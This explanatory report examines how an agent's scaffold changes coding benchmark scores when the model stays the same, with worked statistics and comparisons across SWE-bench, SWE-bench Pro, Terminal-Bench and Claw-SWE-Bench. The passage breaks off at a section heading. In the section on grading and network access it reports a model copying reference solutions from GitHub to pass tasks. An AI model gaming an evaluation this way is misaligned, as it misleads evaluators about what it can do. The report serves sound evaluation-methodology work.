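# How much an agent's scaffold changes benchmark scores when the model stays the same

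## What is an agent scaffold, and how is its effect measured?

A language model takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a language model running inside a program, called a scaffold, that carries out the model's requests. The scaffold runs a command or opens a file, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the job ends. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the handling of long records, the loop itself, the retries and the rules for stopping. Many writers call it a harness, a word engineers also use for the software that runs and grades a benchmark.

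An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic grading. Scores are usually listed under a model's name, but they also depend on the scaffold, or harness, used with the model. For example, R&D World (2026) compiled a table from developers' launch documents with a column for each model, and in the row for one agent benchmark, only one entry names the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. This report examines how much the score changes when H changes and M stays the same. Published results range from no detectable difference to 30 points or more, partly because studies differ in what they held constant and how they measured the effect.

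### One bug fix, step by step

One task in a widely used benchmark comes from a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django used to accept usernames that ended in a line break, because it checked them against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python a closing `$` also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, in two validators in the same file, one for ASCII usernames and one for Unicode usernames. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the bug report and the fix, which together make up the task.

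A model on its own can only reply to the complaint with a suggestion. It needs a scaffold to open Django's files, change them or run anything. *SWE-bench Verified*, an account by the research group Epoch AI of how it runs the benchmark of that name, describes a simple scaffold. A run on the username bug might go like this.

The scaffold first sends a prompt, which determines what the model knows about the task at the outset. Epoch AI's prompt contains the complaint, information about the code repository, the available tools and the budget in tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. It also includes an instruction not to modify the tests, because the grader uses the repository's own tests and a sensible rewrite that renames a method would fail them.

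The model replies with a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that requests an action, in this case perhaps a search for "UsernameValidator". The scaffold's design also determines which actions the model can request. Epoch AI's scaffold offers a command line (bash), a text editor and a tool for applying patches. With a bash-only scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent, the model must edit files with shell commands.

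Next the scaffold executes the search. Its author has already decided how long a command may run and what happens when a request is malformed. The scaffold then returns the output to the model, in full or trimmed. Since the model keeps no memory between calls, a simple scaffold sends the entire history each time, so total token use grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. A scaffold for longer jobs may replace older history with a summary, a technique engineers call compaction.

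Suppose the model then opens the file and replaces `$` with `\Z` in the first validator but overlooks the second. Some scaffolds would let it finish there. Others would require a plan before the first edit, run tests after each change, or start a fresh attempt when a check fails, and any of these might expose the incomplete fix. The run ends when the model says it is done or a stopping rule ends it. Epoch AI's scaffold, for example, forces the model to submit its current work once it has used more than 2 million uncached tokens or 20 million cached ones. The benchmark runs its hidden tests only after the run ends. Some of these tests failed before the repair and should now pass, while others passed before and must still pass.

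Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) introduce a notation for this record in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. At step k, the model receives a context C_k and generates a response G_k, and the environment returns a result R_k. If the scaffold only appends to the history, the full record, or trajectory, is C₁, G₁, R₁, G₂, R₂, …, G_K, R_K. The model writes only the G terms. The scaffold composes C₁, determines the form in which each R reaches the model, and affects the number of steps, K.

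### What counts as a scaffold change

Guo and colleagues divide the harness into six parts. Changing any of them while keeping the model the same is a scaffold change. The observation interface converts raw output into a form the model can read. The context manager chooses what goes into the prompt at each step. The control loop handles planning, retries, delegation and stopping. The action interface defines the tools, and the state store keeps notes, files and checkpoints. The last part, verification and governance, runs checks and enforces permissions. Replacing Codex, OpenAI's agent software for its own models, with mini-SWE-agent changes most of these parts, while removing the text editor from Epoch AI's scaffold changes only one.

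A comparison of scaffolds means little unless everything else stays the same, including the model version, its reasoning setting (how much the model deliberates before acting) and its sampling temperature (how random its word choices are). Bjarnason and colleagues ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview in one minimal scaffold at two temperatures. It solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Someone comparing scaffolds without matching temperatures could have attributed that eleven-point difference to the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) accordingly reports each score for a "system", meaning one model at one effort setting in one scaffold. This report calls that combination an "agent system".

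The tasks must also match, and scores on the same benchmark can come from different sets of tasks. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and reports that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Repairs to tasks can matter more. In May 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives scores from before and after the repairs for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, and in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. The model scored 4.9 points lower in Claude Code than in Terminus 2 before the repairs, and 6.3 points higher afterwards. Chance may explain some of that reversal, since scores on this benchmark have margins of error of two or three points, but a study of scaffolds on the old tasks would have found that the model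 scored higher in Terminus 2.

Eight of the 28 faulty tasks had given agents too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid approach to finish. Tight limits penalise slow scaffolds, so every scaffold must get the same budget, preferably a generous one. This budget needs to be distinguished from a scaffold's own stopping rules. Dan and colleagues gave every scaffold 50 minutes per task, but treated mini-SWE-agent's 30-second limit on each command as part of that scaffold.

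Grading and network access also need to be controlled. With the network open, one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub, the site that hosts the original code, on 351 tasks it had "solved"; with GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those. A scaffold with a web tool would therefore score well on an open network because the model could copy answers. Dan and colleagues blocked all network access except the connection to the model. In 13 of the 5,778 runs in their scaffold comparison, the grader crashed because the agent had rebuilt a software module against the scaffold's copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, and the grader used a different copy. They counted those runs as failures. It is debatable whether the crashes were an effect of the scaffold or an accident of the test, but 13 runs are too few to affect the results much.

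Terminal-Bench applies the same logic in its version numbers. A change to the tasks, prompts, tools or computing resources raises the first number and requires everyone to rerun their agents. A change to the grading alone raises the second number, and old runs only need to be regraded. Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade changed the scaffold, the environments and the token limits together. Scores rose significantly, but nobody can tell from them how much the scaffold contributed.

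### The benchmarks

SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from problems that programmers reported and resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must produce a change that passes hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset that OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as more reliable. Three engineers independently reviewed each candidate task to screen out those with unclear reports or unfair tests.

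Verified is close to saturated, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that the remaining failures provide little information about the agents. The top entries in R&D World's table for June 2026 are 95.5% and 95.0%. These scores are also suspect. OpenAI had reviewers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) faulty enough to be extremely difficult or impossible. A score of 95% is therefore hard to explain unless models have memorized some of the answers. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of the username task, the model recited the fix, which is direct evidence of memorization.

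SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and its solutions often span several files. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Some broken tasks can still be passed, because their tests are too thin to catch an incomplete fix. Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89 to make SWE-bench Pro V2, which has 642. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solves 99.4% of them, so the new version was saturated from the start. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, agent systems still range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

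Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work, including system administration, security and model training. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as an instruction, a sealed computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. The benchmark's versions differ so much that a score is useless without a version number. Version 2.0 appeared in November 2025 with 89 tasks, and version 2.1, a repaired edition, followed in May 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* lists a top score of 91.4%, which is near saturation. Another evaluator, Vals AI, no longer runs version 2.1 on new models, according to its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). Version 3.0 replaced the tasks in July 2026, and the best agent systems solved about 34% of them at launch. Version 4.0 followed in August with 66 of those tasks, many of them revised, and an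 eight-hour limit on each. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* is 67.2%, which leaves room for improvement. Version 4.1 keeps the same tasks and updates the grading.

Saturation limits how much improvement a scaffold study can find. If a model already solves 99.4% of a test in one scaffold, no other scaffold can add more than 0.6 percentage points.

### Telling a real difference from chance

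Scaffold gaps are measured in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Even benchmark maintainers sometimes confuse percentage points with relative change. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 in Claude Code improved "by 12.1%" after the repairs, but the score rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, which is a gain of 12.1 points, or 21% in relative terms.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt. (Coverage, or pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.) Most researchers run an agent only once per task, and a single run is noisy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass-or-fail score p on n tasks as √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% on 500 tasks, that is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 points. The standard error of the difference between two such independent scores is √(2.05² + 2.05²), or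 about 2.9 points. Since 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 standard errors, two independent runs of equally good agents can differ by almost 6 points by chance.

Miller's formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool, so it captures chance in both which tasks the benchmark contains and how a run turns out. Rerunning the same tasks leaves only the second kind. Bjarnason and colleagues did this on SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs for each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable.

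Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% ± 3.1 and states that the margin reflects variation between runs. The margin therefore indicates where another run on the same 66 tasks would land. There is more uncertainty about how well the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. By Miller's formula, a score based on one attempt at each of 66 tasks has a standard error of nearly 6 points.

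A paired comparison removes much of the noise by comparing the scaffolds task by task instead of comparing their totals. The analyst sets aside every task that both scaffolds solved or both failed. If a model solves 40 of 500 tasks only under scaffold A and 25 only under scaffold B, the gap is 15 tasks, or 3.0 points. Each task scores +1 if the model solved it only under A, −1 if only under B, and 0 otherwise. The variance of those scores is 65/500 − 0.03², about 0.129, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.129/500), or 1.6 points, and the 95% interval is roughly −0.2 to 6.2. Without pairing, the interval would be about −2.7 to 8.7.

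The narrower interval still includes zero, and the split in the tasks that only one scaffold solved is also inconclusive. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of these 65 tasks would be equally likely to be solved by either one, and a split at least as lopsided as 40 to 25 would occur about 8% of the time. Many papers report improvements of about three points, but a lead of that size in one run of 500 tasks is not enough to show that one scaffold is better.

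The 65 contested tasks are weak evidence that A and B are good at different things, because two runs of the same scaffold can differ on nearly as large a share of tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of one scaffold with GPT-4 on a smaller subset of SWE-bench. Each run solved between 17.33% and 18.67% of tasks, with an average of 17.94%. On average, at least one of two runs solved 23.89% of tasks, which implies that two runs disagreed on about 12% of tasks, compared with 13% for A and B in the worked example.

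Running each scaffold several times and comparing the averages task by task reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing and averaging together let a controlled experiment detect differences several times smaller than it otherwise could. A large gap can be clear even from one run per task. When Dan and colleagues ran the open-weight model Inkling once per task in two scaffolds, it solved 18 tasks only with Pi and 66 only with OpenCode. The gap is 7.5 points, with an interval from 4.7 to 10.2, well above zero. Another model, GLM-5.3, solved 15 tasks only with mini-SWE-agent and 21 only with Pi, a gap of 0.9 points that a rerun could easily reverse.

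## How far apart do scaffolds put one model on software-engineering tests?

The scaffold spread is the gap, in percentage points, between one model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds on the same tasks. On software-engineering benchmarks, published spreads range from under one point to almost 50. In many of the largest, something besides the scaffold also changed, such as the model version, the organisation running the test or how the agent submitted its answer.

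### Early comparisons on SWE-bench Verified

Guo and colleagues collected published scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. The model solved 33.6% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, a scaffold with its own file viewer and editor, and 53.6% in PatchPilot, which takes the model through fixed stages of locating, reproducing, repairing and checking a bug. *PatchPilot* (2025) gives the same result, 268 of 500 tasks, at $0.99 per task.

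That 20-point spread probably overstates the effect of the scaffold. The survey dates the SWE-agent entry 20 June 2024, but where the model version behind other entries is known, its notes give it as 22 October 2024, so the June run cannot have used that version. The other five scaffolds all score between 49.0% and 53.6%, although their designs differ greatly. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps with no interactive loop, while OpenHands gives the model a full working environment with a web browser. Two single runs on 500 tasks can differ by about six points by chance, which is more than the 4.6-point gap among these five. One of the five is SWE-agent with additional tools, at 49.0%. Either those tools or the newer model could account for its 15-point lead over the June entry.

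In the survey, scores for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from the same year, range from 23.2% in SWE-agent to 38.8% in Agentless. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports 33.2% for GPT-4o in Agentless, so published scores can differ by more than five points even when the model and scaffold have the same names.

The survey's later comparison, labelled "Claude Opus 4 / 4.5", mixes two models. Opus 4 scored 73.2% in SWE-agent with tools, while Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands. The survey's notes also list a score of 67.6% for Opus 4 in mini-SWE-agent, so each model can be compared across two scaffolds. The spread is 5.6 points for Opus 4 and 0.8 points, or four tasks, for Opus 4.5. Lowering the reasoning setting of Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent reduced its score by 2.4 points, three times the difference between its two scaffolds. Guo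 and colleagues caution that their table is not a controlled experiment, because model versions, reasoning settings and retry budgets vary from row to row.

Wizwand's table *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* is more uniform but second-hand, since it aggregates published results. As of February 2026, it lists scores for several models in SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. The gap between a model's highest and lowest scores is 0.7 points for the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-Next, 1.2 for Opus 4.5 and 7.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.0% in SWE-agent.

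Far larger gaps appear on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran models in both SWE-agent and a general-purpose scaffold, HAL Generalist. Switching from SWE-agent to HAL Generalist lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34%, GPT-5's from 46% to 12%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini by nearly 48 points. With only 50 tasks, the 95% interval around a 34-point gap is about 18 points on either side, so the scaffold made a real difference, but the size of that difference is uncertain. These figures also compare a specialised coding tool with a generic one.

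### Epoch AI's two findings

Epoch AI reported in *Why benchmarking is hard* (December 2025) that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. These are maximums, so a typical switch would matter less. Epoch AI still judged that the scaffold affected scores on agentic benchmarks more than the prompt, the computing environment or the scoring method, and that weaker models were especially sensitive to it.

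Epoch AI's own scaffold held some models back. In mid-2025 it used tools taken from SWE-agent, and Brand and Denain found that some models often could not call them correctly, which made the whole attempt fail. Its February 2026 upgrade introduced editing tools in Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats, which Epoch AI chose because many developers had already adopted them.

Epoch AI did not quantify the rise in scores that followed the upgrade. The new tools were only part of the upgrade, but they probably contributed, given the earlier trouble with tool calls. Anyone who compared a model tested in January with another tested in March would have mistaken some of the upgrade's effect for progress in AI. Epoch AI's default chart now leaves out all results from before the upgrade.

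### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for the nearly saturated SWE-bench Verified, and researchers moved their comparisons there.

The SWE-bench Pro result that writers cite most readily is for Claude Opus 4.5. Zhang and colleagues report that it scored 45.9% in the standard scaffold of Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, and 55.4% in Claude Code. They note that this 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9 points separating six leading models in Scale's scaffold. Scale produced the lower score, and its research arm, Scale Labs, describes running its first tests in SWE-agent. The higher score is self-reported, according to an April 2026 chart by the software firm Quesma (2026). Because the scores come from separate experiments, the runs may have differed in time limits, prompts or reasoning settings as well as in scaffold.

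A third evaluator, the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), ran models on all 731 public tasks in Terminus-2, which gives the model only a terminal. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a score of 51.4% for Opus 4.5, almost exactly the 51.6% that Anthropic reported. With only a terminal, the model thus made up more than half of the difference between Scale's score and the one for Claude Code. The remaining four points are within the roughly five-point difference that chance could produce between two single runs on 731 tasks.

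CAIS also ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 in both Terminus-2 and Codex. This comparison is much better controlled because the same team ran the same tasks on the same kind of machine, with 100 minutes per task and every model at its highest reasoning setting. CAIS hid the repositories' Git history and blocked GitHub.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain in Codex (points) | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
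| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 | 52.4% |

The smallest model, nano, gained most from Codex. Its 14.7-point gain is well beyond chance, but the full-size model's 4.2-point gain is not. The scaffold also changed how the models compare. The full-size model leads nano by 13.1 points in Terminus-2, which would suggest that it is much better at this work, but by only 2.6 points in Codex, a lead that could disappear in a rerun. For the older GPT-5, CAIS reports a gap of about 25 points in favour of Codex.

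CAIS did not test why Codex helps. OpenAI may have trained the models on tools like those in Codex, which would make a small model perform worse in an unfamiliar scaffold. Codex may also be the better program. Comparing Codex with Terminus-2 on models from other developers would help separate these explanations.

A standard scaffold sometimes gives the higher score. Morph (2026), a vendor of search tools for coding agents, reports that Scale scored GPT-5.4 at the highest reasoning setting at 59.1%, with a margin of 3.6 points. That is above both CAIS's result in Codex and OpenAI's own figure. The four published scores for this model span 8.6 points and do not rank consistently by scaffold.

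### Claw-SWE-Bench

The studies so far either compared two scaffolds or pieced together results from several organisations. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) designed *Claw-SWE-Bench* to make the scaffold a controlled variable. They study OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that people use for office work, web browsing and coding, along with similar programs that they call "claws". The benchmark has 350 real GitHub issues from 43 repositories in eight language groups. Fifty are Python tasks from SWE-bench Verified Mini and the other 300 come from a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

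In the first version of the study, from June 2026, the team ran five scaffolds with two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and the smaller Qwen 3.6-flash. Every scaffold received the same task prompt, which sets out eight phases, from reading the issue to a final review. Each had one attempt at a task, with limits of one hour per task and three minutes per shell command. The team took the finished patch from the repository the same way each time and graded it with the standard SWE-bench software. Each scaffold kept its own system prompt, tools, memory and stopping rules, because these were under study.

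| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.4% | 66.0% |
| Hermes | 71.1% | 62.6% |
| ZeroClaw | 70.3% | 58.3% |
| GenericAgent | 63.1% | 38.6% |
| nanobot | 60.9% | 47.4% |

Scores vary across scaffolds by 12.5 points for GLM 5.1 and 27.4 points for Qwen 3.6-flash. With 350 tasks and one run each, chance can produce a gap of about seven points, so both spreads are real, but the order of the top three scaffolds with GLM 5.1 is uncertain. The weaker model again depended more on its scaffold. Switching from GLM to Qwen lowered the score by 7.4 points in OpenClaw and 24.5 in GenericAgent.

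The team also ran nine models in OpenClaw. Scores ranged from 48.6% for Seed 2.0-mini to 78.0% for GPT 5.5, a difference of 29.4 points. Zheng and colleagues compare this with the 27.4-point range across scaffolds for Qwen and conclude that the scaffold is a first-order factor. The conclusion is reasonable, but the similarity of the two ranges means little because each depends heavily on one extreme score. Without Seed 2.0-mini, the models span 16.6 points, and without GenericAgent, the scaffolds span 18.6 points with Qwen. The comparison also uses Qwen, whose scores varied more across scaffolds than GLM 5.1's did. For GLM 5.1, the range across scaffolds was less than half the range across the nine models.

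The controls had some gaps. Nanobot stopped after 30 turns, ZeroClaw after 50 and Hermes after 300. In a later version of the paper, OpenClaw runs averaged 57 turns with GLM 5.1 and 68 with Qwen. Scaffolds count turns differently, but nanobot may well have run out of turns on tasks it could have finished. If so, raising its turn limit would have narrowed the spread. The settings also list a "high" reasoning effort for Hermes alone, and some Hermes and nanobot runs went through a different company's servers. Either difference could have shifted a score by a few points.

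That later version repeats the experiment on a larger scale, with seven scaffolds, three models and three full runs of each combination, or 22,050 attempts in all. The widest spread was still on Qwen 3.6-flash, at 24.3 points, so a large spread for this model does not depend on one lucky or unlucky run. The ranking was less stable. Hermes replaced OpenClaw as the scaffold with the highest average, and it led with every model. In a separate single run, OpenClaw with Qwen scored 60.9%, five points below its result in the first version. With Qwen, Nanobot's gap to the best scaffold shrank from 18.6 points to 10.3.

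The third model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was the newest and usually the strongest. It scored from 71.5% in GenericAgent to 81.7% in Hermes, a spread of 10.2 points, and its score in nanobot was within 2.1 points of the top. In other recent comparisons, the gaps between scaffolds were too small to detect, as with GLM-5.3 on SWE-bench Pro V2.

### A 54-point jump from handing in the patch

The largest gap in *Claw-SWE-Bench* comes from a different experiment, which connected OpenClaw to the benchmark in two ways, both using GLM 5.1 as the model. OpenClaw solved 19.1% of the tasks with the simple connection and 73.4% with the full one.

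The reason is that SWE-bench grades only an agent's patch, not its explanation or working files. It applies the patch, which must be in a format called a unified diff, to a clean copy of the code and runs the tests. For the Django username bug, the patch would contain each changed line, several unchanged lines around it and a header with line numbers and line counts. If the model miscounts the lines or misquotes an unchanged one, the patch may not apply, and the task counts as a failure even if `\Z` was the right repair.

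The simple connection asked the model to type this diff as its final answer, and 69.1% of the diffs failed to apply. With the full connection, the model edited the files directly and a program compared them with the originals to generate the diff. In the later version of the paper, with three runs of each, the simple connection scored 19.3% and the full connection scored 71.2%, and fewer than 1.5% of the patches failed to apply.

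Much of the jump from 19.1% to 73.4% seems to have come from getting more patches to apply. In the first version, about 31% of the patches applied and 19.1% of all tasks were solved, so roughly 62% of the patches that applied were correct, which is much closer to the later score. The comparison is rough, because short, easy fixes are also easier to write as a diff. The full connection also came with a more detailed prompt and a cleaner workspace, and Zheng and colleagues did not test those separately.

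OpenClaw was the scaffold in both conditions, so it would be wrong to add these 54 points to the 12.5 or 27.4 points between scaffolds, or to cite them as the benefit of a better agent. The simple connection mostly tested whether GLM 5.1 can write a diff by hand, a task programmers leave to software. All five scaffolds in the main comparison used the full connection, so this problem does not explain the differences between their scores.

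### Broken connections, working methods and tuning

Delivery failures are one kind of mismatch between a model and the software around it. DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight reasoning model, scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools in 2025, while its developer reported 57.6% in Agentless. Brand and Denain cite this gap as an example of how much scaffolds matter, but they also saw that some models failed because they could not call the tools. Agentless does not need an interactive series of tool calls, so malformed calls may explain part of the 24.6-point gap. The programming interface that connects a scaffold to the model can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and a widely used standard one.

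Faults of this kind leave traces in the logs, such as rejected tool calls, patches that do not apply and empty answers. An evaluator who finds such a fault can usually fix it, which narrows the gap without changing how the agent works. GPT-5's 12% in HAL Generalist is low enough to suspect such a fault, but the total score is not enough to confirm it.

When the connection works and scores still differ, the scaffolds are affecting how the model does the task. The main comparison in *Claw-SWE-Bench* is the best evidence for this among the studies here, because every scaffold edited real files and submitted them in the same way. The scaffolds differed in how they let the model search and edit, what results they showed it, and when they made it stop. CAIS's results for GPT-5.4 mini and nano probably belong here too. However, these effects are hard to separate cleanly from connection problems.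 A model that knows one editing format but is given another may produce valid requests and still make clumsy edits, which reflects both a poor fit between model and scaffold and a difference in method.

Developers' published scores add to the spread because developers can adjust the scaffold, prompts and settings to suit their own model. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in the scaffold of its developer, xAI, according to Zhang and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. For Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, Guo and colleagues find that developers' scores exceed the best open-source ones by about two to three points. They attribute the gap to prompt design, selection among several candidate answers and extra computation. Those scaffolds are closed, so outsiders cannot check which of these mattered. SWE-bench's maintainers,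 by contrast, fix errors and clarify the prompt in their bash-only scaffold but do not tune it for higher scores.

CAIS's runs give some idea of how much advantage a developer has once the scaffold is public. In Codex, its scores for the three GPT-5.4 models were 3.0, 3.7 and 0.3 points below OpenAI's. All three were lower, but each difference is small enough to be chance. For Claude Opus 4.6, CAIS measured 56.7% in a plain terminal, 3.3 points more than Anthropic had reported.

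## How do tools and edit formats change the score?

A model can act only through the commands its scaffold offers, and its only feedback is the text they return. If a command is hard to write correctly or returns misleading text, a model can work out the right fix and still fail to make it. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) describes editing as a contract between a model and a program, in which the model writes text and the program turns it into a changed file by fixed rules. The model has to get both the change and its format right. GLM 5.1 often got the format wrong when it typed diffs by hand, and most of them failed to apply.

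### One edit in three formats

The fix for the Django username bug changes two identical lines in one file. Suppose they are lines 10 and 20.

In the simplest format, the model writes out the whole file with both lines corrected, and the program saves it. The edit always applies because there is no old text to match. But the model must also copy every other line correctly, and any mistake becomes part of the patch. Rewriting a 3,000-line file to change two lines is also slow and expensive.

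With search-and-replace, the model quotes the old text and supplies the new:

```
old:  regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
new:  regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

This is much shorter, but it would probably fail here because the old text occurs twice and many tools reject an edit unless the match is unique. The model would have to also quote the line above, which names the class, or use an option that replaces every match. It must also reproduce the old text exactly, including the spaces. More rarely, the edit can fail because the code itself contains the markers that separate old text from new, as *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) points out.

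A line-anchored edit refers to the place by number:

```
replace line 10 with:  regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
replace line 20 with:  regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The model no longer has to quote anything, but the line numbers can go out of date. If the model first adds a one-line comment at the top of the file, every line below it moves down by one. Line 20 is now the heading of the second class, and the edit overwrites it.

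All three formats are in use today. GitHub Copilot, for example, suggests edits as patches anchored to specific lines. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) found these patches more compact than rewriting the surrounding code.

### SWE-agent and the agent-computer interface

In 2024 a Princeton team argued in *SWE-agent* that language models need software designed for them, much as programmers work better in a code editor than at a bare command line. The team coined the term "agent-computer interface" for the commands a model can use and the format of the output it gets back. Its scaffold added search commands, a file viewer and an editor to an ordinary Linux shell.

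The search commands find file names, or text within a file or directory. If there are more than 50 matches, they return only a suggestion to search for something more specific. The viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time, along with the number of lines above and below. The edit command replaces a range of lines, and a syntax checker examines each edit before it is applied. If the edit would introduce an error, the scaffold discards it and returns the error message with the code before and after. Otherwise, it displays the result. The checker would catch the misplaced edit to line 20, because a class without its heading is not valid Python.

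With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench. The same model solved 1.3% when a program retrieved relevant files and asked for a patch in one step. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, the model solved 18.0% in SWE-agent and 11.0% with only a shell, a difference of 7.0 points. The SWE-agent paper's introduction gives the difference as 10.7 points, which matches the shell agent's score of 7.3% without a worked example in its prompt. The 7.0-point figure is fairer because both agents had a worked example.

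The team then removed or altered one part at a time.

| Change to SWE-agent | SWE-bench Lite | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | |
| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Search displays one match at a time | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| Viewer displays the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| Viewer displays 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
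| Model sees all earlier output in full | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No worked example | 16.3% | −1.7 |

One percentage point is only three tasks, and two runs at these scores can differ by nearly six points by chance. The evidence is therefore good for the edit command, borderline for the one-at-a-time search, and weak for the rest.

Without the edit command, the model had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, a shell program that substitutes text. `sed` is awkward for changes that span several lines, and it prints nothing to confirm what it did. Another tool showed search results one at a time, like the "find next" button in a text editor. With this tool, GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every match, which could use up its budget or its context window, and it scored lower than with no search commands.

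Even with the full interface, 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit. Attempts to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% after one failure. The team used GPT-4o to classify the unsolved Lite tasks, and it attributed 23.4% to chains of failed edits and 52.0% to solutions that were wrong or too narrow. A better editor could have helped with the failed edits, but it probably wouldn't have corrected those solutions.

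### Agentless

A scaffold can also avoid badly chosen actions by not letting the model choose them. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) argued that models of the time used tools imprecisely and that one wrong step could cause errors in all the later ones. Its program follows a fixed sequence and calls the model only to answer a set question at each step.

The program first locates the fault. It gives the model the bug report and the repository's directory tree, and the model lists the most suspicious files. The program adds files that resemble the report. It then gives the model a skeleton of each file, which contains little more than class and function headings, and the model selects the relevant classes and functions. Given their code, the model selects where to edit. The program repeats this last step to get four sets of locations, and for each set the model generates ten patches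 in search-and-replace format.

That leaves 40 candidate patches to validate. The model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug, and the program runs them alongside the repository's existing tests. The program then submits the most common patch among those that do best.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per task, while SWE-agent solved 18.3% at $2.53. Part of this lead came from choosing among 40 patches. When Xia and colleagues submitted the most common patch without running tests, the score was 25.7%. Adding the existing tests raised it to 27.0%, and adding generated tests raised it to 32.0%.

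Showing the model less of each file also helped. When it read skeletons instead of complete files, its selection contained the correct place to edit in 58.3% of tasks, up from 53.7%, and the step cost $0.02 instead of $0.15.

*PatchPilot* notes that because Agentless follows a fixed sequence, it cannot revise its patches or reconsider where the fault lies if every patch fails validation. Xia and colleagues also found that closed-source agents did better on bug reports that gave no clue to the bug's location, where free searching is useful. OpenAI still used Agentless to report the coding scores of GPT-4o and o1, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a simplified version so that training could focus on writing the repair.

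### An experiment that changed only the edit tool

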